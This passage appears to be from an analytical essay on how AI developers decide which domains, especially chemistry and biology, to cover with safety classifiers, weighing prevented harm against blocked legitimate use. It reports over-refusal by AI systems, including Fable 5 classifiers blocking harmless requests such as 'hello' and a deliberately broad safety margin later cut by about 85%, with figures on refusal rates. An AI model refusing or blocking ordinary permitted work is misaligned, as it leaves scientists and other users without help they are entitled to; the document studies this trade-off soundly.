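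They might also disagree about what to compare the model with. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection judges a model by the danger it adds to what comparable open models already offer. Beam scored 62.4% on the WMDP chemistry questions, near the bottom of the 58.6% to 78.2% range among the open models Reflection compared. On this approach *H* is small, because someone whom Beam refused could use another model.

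If every developer left a domain unprotected because its own models added little to the danger from other developers' systems, nobody would protect the domain. Anthropic tries to avoid this by estimating both how much danger its models add to that existing danger and how much there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. The second estimate gives a developer a reason to protect the domain even when others have not.

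A company that runs a model on its own computers can add a classifier months after release. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, as Reflection does, it cannot take back downloaded copies or force their users to adopt a new safeguard. So if a test might change the decision about whether to protect a domain, the developer of an open model has a much stronger reason to run it before release.

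### Choosing how much to block

There are usually options between full protection and none. Suppose a narrow classifier, which blocks only requests with no legitimate use, prevents 60 units of harm and has drawbacks equal to 1 unit. A broad classifier prevents 100 units and has drawbacks equal to 10. The narrow classifier is worth using once *p* exceeds about 0.02. Replacing it with the broad one would prevent another 40 units of harm but add 9 units of drawbacks, so the switch is worthwhile only once *p* exceeds 0.225.

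A narrow classifier with smaller drawbacks therefore changes both decisions. At *p* = 0.05, the developer should use the narrow classifier, although the broad one's drawbacks would outweigh its benefits. At *p* = 0.15, the broad classifier would be better than no classifier, but the narrow one is better still.

This reasoning could justify Anthropic's policy for Opus 5, which blocks a small part of chemistry without a dedicated test of chemical weapons capability. But Anthropic does not present such a calculation, and the result depends on how much harm the narrow classifier prevents. It may prevent little in chemistry, where harmful and legitimate planning or troubleshooting can look much the same. If the narrow classifier prevented only 10 units of harm at a cost of 1, a developer should not use it until *p* reached 0.10, and above that the broad classifier would be better.

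Anthropic appears to block chemistry more widely on its stronger models. In a support page, it describes the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 as "intentionally broad" and says that blocked requests about biology, chemistry and the life sciences may go to Opus 5 instead. Broader blocking on stronger models is consistent with the rule, because a more capable model is more likely to be over the threshold in any given domain.

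Another way to decide what to block is to consider whether a restriction would hinder attackers more than defenders. In cybersecurity, Anthropic allows Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but not in compiled programs, the form in which computers run it. Both tasks require similar skills, but defenders usually have their software's source code and attackers often do not, so blocking only work on compiled programs hinders attackers more.

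Similar distinctions may be harder for a developer to find in chemistry. Academic chemists, companies and attackers can all start from the same published research, so a developer can tell less about who a person is from the material they bring to the model. The quantity someone wants to make might be a better guide, though industrial chemists also work at large scale.

### What broad coverage costs

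Anthropic accepted the drawbacks of broad blocking to release Claude Fable 5 sooner. In July 2026, it described the model as its most capable on general access. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that a precise classifier takes time to develop, and that starting with a very broad one let people use the model in the meantime.

Anthropic made a similar trade-off when it set the classifiers. *Redeploying Fable 5* describes how the company deliberately blocks some requests it knows are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. Anthropic made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and expected the extra blocks to frustrate users.

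Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% by August 2026. If this change was right, most of the original blocks had stopped acceptable requests. The company still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Toxicology is the study of how substances cause harm, so a safeguard aimed at biology also affects some people who work with chemicals.

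If harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks can be harmless. Suppose 100 out of every million biology requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of them but blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It would block 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so roughly 99% of its blocks would be mistakes. Extending the classifier to an untested domain would add mistakes of this kind, and the developer would have less experience telling them apart from real threats.

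A classifier can make a model nearly useless to one scientist while hardly affecting the average user. Mike Famulare, a research scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, filed a bug report saying that Fable 5's classifier switched him to a weaker model at the start of essentially every session, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* describes his report and several similar ones. These complaints don't establish how often the problem occurs, and a software fault may explain some of them.

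Something the user did not type may cause such blocks. According to Anthropic, the classifier checks memory, files, web search results and material from connected services as well as the user's latest message. Famulare reported that the model had not read any files in his sessions, which rules out only some of these sources.

#### Over-refusal figures

Developers publish the share of harmless requests that a model declines, but these figures can leave out most of a classifier's downsides. The table gives developers' own test results for three models.

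| Model | Harmless requests in the test | Share not answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Sensitive topics, through the programming interface | 0.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Sensitive topics, in the consumer app | 0.47% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Sensitive topics, through the programming interface | 0.01% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Sensitive topics, in the consumer app | 0.49% |
| Beam | Reflection's general safety test | 18.5% |
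| Beam | BioTIER's acceptable biology questions | 2.8% |

Fable 5 has the lowest figure in the table, even though its classifiers blocked so much biology that Anthropic later removed most of the blocks. This is probably because the test measures only the model's own refusals. Anthropic says its results for Opus 5 exclude production safeguards such as real-time probes, and the Fable 5 figures presumably do too. The test also covers 16 policy areas, so even a high refusal rate in biology might barely change the total.

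The *Beam Model Technical Report* shows Beam declining or redirecting nearly a fifth of harmless requests on one test and fewer than 3% on another, so the choice of questions matters a great deal. A reader cannot compare either figure with Anthropic's. To learn how much a chemical safeguard hinders legitimate users, a developer would have to test it on real chemists' requests with the classifier switched on.

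A model can refuse many more hazardous requests without refusing many more harmless ones. Beam refused 64.6% of BioTIER's high-risk biology requests, while ten of the other twelve models refused 35.9% or fewer. It answered 97.2% of the acceptable questions, compared with 97.7% to 100% for the others. There were only 144 acceptable questions, so Beam refused about four. Reflection also found that a larger version of the model it used for safety training refused nearly half as many harmless requests as a smaller one and did only slightly worse on harmful requests. As models improve, the same level of protection may therefore require refusing fewer harmless requests.

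#### Exemptions and weaker models

Developers can reduce the burden on legitimate users by exempting people they have vetted. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that one large life-sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions from its classifiers, and that a few hundred other users also had exemptions. It also offers models without the classifiers on secure networks to people with US security clearances. Since November 2025, it has granted exemptions at large organisations only to the employees who need them, rather than to the whole organisation.

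Exemptions also weaken the safeguard, because an exempt employee could misuse the model or lose control of an account. Exemptions help some scientists more than others. When Anthropic introduced the system in 2025, it offered access to organisations it already had a relationship with, after checking their legitimacy, security and record of compliance. A small laboratory without such a relationship could need access just as much and wait much longer for it.

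In September 2026, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced the newest arrangement, a programme developed with the US government to give scientists access to the advanced biology capabilities of Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said it expected to open enrolment soon. A similar programme for chemistry would need people who can judge whether a chemist's work justifies access, so extending a classifier to a new field also means extending the vetting.

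Passing blocked requests to a weaker model makes blocking less disruptive for legitimate users. A chemist whose request Fable 5 blocks may still get an answer from Opus 5. The difference in quality may be small for routine questions, but it is larger for difficult research, where scientists have the most to gain from the stronger model.

### Checking the inference cheaply

A developer that doesn't run a full set of tests in the untested domain can still run a spot check, using a few harmless tasks to see whether the inference holds.

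The simplest method is to draw tasks at random from a broad list of work in the domain. If a model can do 30% of the work, ten random tasks have about a 97% chance of including at least one that it can do. If it can do only 5%, the chance falls to 40%. A small sample is therefore good at detecting widespread ability but can easily miss ability limited to a few tasks. Even if the model fails all ten tasks, the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of the work it can do is about 26%.

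Random tasks may happen to resemble those already tested, so the developer should also choose some that are as different as possible. After testing biology, it would learn little from a chemistry task that mostly involves proteins, and more from one that involves scaling up a process, interpreting a spectrum or checking the notation for a molecule. If the model does well on these more distant tasks too, the inference probably holds for tasks closer to those already tested. If it fails, a few intermediate tasks can show roughly where the inference stops working.

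The tasks should test skills, not knowledge of listed substances. For example, a developer could ask the model to plan an ordinary synthesis, explain why an experiment failed and revise the plan after an unexpected result.

Toxicologists face a similar problem when they infer one chemical's toxicity from tests on its relatives, a method called read-across. The European Chemicals Agency accepts it in place of new tests only if a company explains why the property in question should be similar and supports the explanation with data. For example, the company might show that the body converts both chemicals into the same substance. A similar structure is not enough by itself, and a good argument about one kind of toxicity does not automatically apply to another. An AI developer could do the same by naming the skill it expects to carry over, citing results from both domains and limiting its conclusion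 to that skill. However, a chemical's properties stay the same, while a developer has to repeat the exercise when it trains a new model.

Specialists in the untested field from outside the company should choose at least some of the tasks, because they know which problems are difficult and which mistakes would matter. The developer should ask more than one specialist and give them some of the same problems. Shared problems would have made it easier to work out why three chemists disagreed about Claude Mythos 5.1.

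The developer should check the safeguard as well as the model. A specialist could write a set of clearly acceptable requests from ordinary chemical work and another set that the classifier should block, and the developer could count the classifier's mistakes on each. This would cost much less than an uplift trial. The developer would also learn about *c* and about how well the safeguard works. The decision requires information about both, which the developer cannot get by testing the model's capability.
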